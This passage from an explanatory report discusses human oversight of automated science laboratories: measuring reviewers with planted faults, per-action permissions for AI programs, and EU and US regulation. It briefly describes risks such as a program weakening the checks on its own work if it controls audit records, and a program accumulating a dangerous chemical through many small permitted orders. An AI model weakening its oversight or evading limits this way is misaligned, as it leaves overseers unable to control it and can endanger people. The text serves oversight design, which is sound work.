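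The laboratory should also measure how well she does. Xu and colleagues propose testing an automated audit by planting known faults in the data, then counting how many bad records it rejects and how often its decisions are right overall. The same test would work for a person. If the laboratory mixes 20 faulty results into her normal work and she catches 12, her catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planting 100 would narrow that range to about 50% to 70%, but reviewing them would take 17 hours. The test must also include sound results, or she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

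A reviewer may score low because she has too little time or the display hides what she needs to see, rather than because she is careless. If she still catches few errors after the laboratory has fixed those problems, the laboratory would do better to use her time elsewhere and pay for another measurement. If she does catch errors, she needs the authority to stop the loop, even when this leaves an expensive robot idle.

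### Permission for each action

Yang and colleagues propose setting permissions by action and setting, rather than giving a program more freedom in everything once it has performed well. A program could run low-risk code by itself, with limits on computing power and network access, but would need approval to use scarce materials, operate physical instruments, see sensitive data or contact people outside the laboratory. In King's terms, the same program might work at level 4 when analysing old data and at level 2 when handling a toxic gas.

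Yang and colleagues would narrow these permissions if the program's confidence stopped matching its accuracy, or if it moved beyond the conditions in which it had shown competence. A good record with one furnace wouldn't justify letting it operate a different one in another laboratory. They also want to keep the permission settings, the audit records and the means of undoing changes out of the program's ordinary control, since it could otherwise weaken the checks on its own work.

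They apply similar reasoning to claims. A speculative idea can stay in the system's memory with its uncertainty noted, but a claim that would change how the laboratory works needs stronger and more independent tests. They add that independence comes in degrees, since two reviewing programs may share a model and a repeat experiment may reuse the same flawed analysis. They therefore want reports to state what differed between the original test and the check.

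Yang and colleagues propose this but don't report testing whether it prevents accidents. A series of permitted actions can also add up to something nobody would have approved. A program might order a small, harmless amount of a chemical every day until the laboratory held a dangerous quantity. Permissions would therefore need to cover totals and combinations as well as single actions. Even so, letting routine actions proceed without approval would make requests for approval rare enough to get the reviewer's full attention.

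### Laws and public programmes

The European Union's AI Act usually doesn't require human oversight of an automated loop that searches for catalysts. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose chatbot used by a chemist wouldn't obviously qualify, since its makers didn't develop it only for research. Even without the exemption, the Act's human oversight requirements, in Article 14, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring and for many medical devices.

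Article 14 is still a useful description of real oversight. When it takes effect, providers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

Rules for medicines get stricter as decisions get closer to patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) excluded drug discovery. For AI used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, it judged risk by how much the AI's output contributes to a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles that also include validation and oversight in proportion to risk. This approach is close to the rule above, since both put the most scrutiny where a good independent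 check is missing and an error could hurt someone.

Public programmes are also preparing for automated laboratories. The executive order that launched the US government's Genesis Mission in November 2025 required the Department of Energy to review which of its robotic laboratories could run experiments directed by AI, and what technical and operational standards that work would need.
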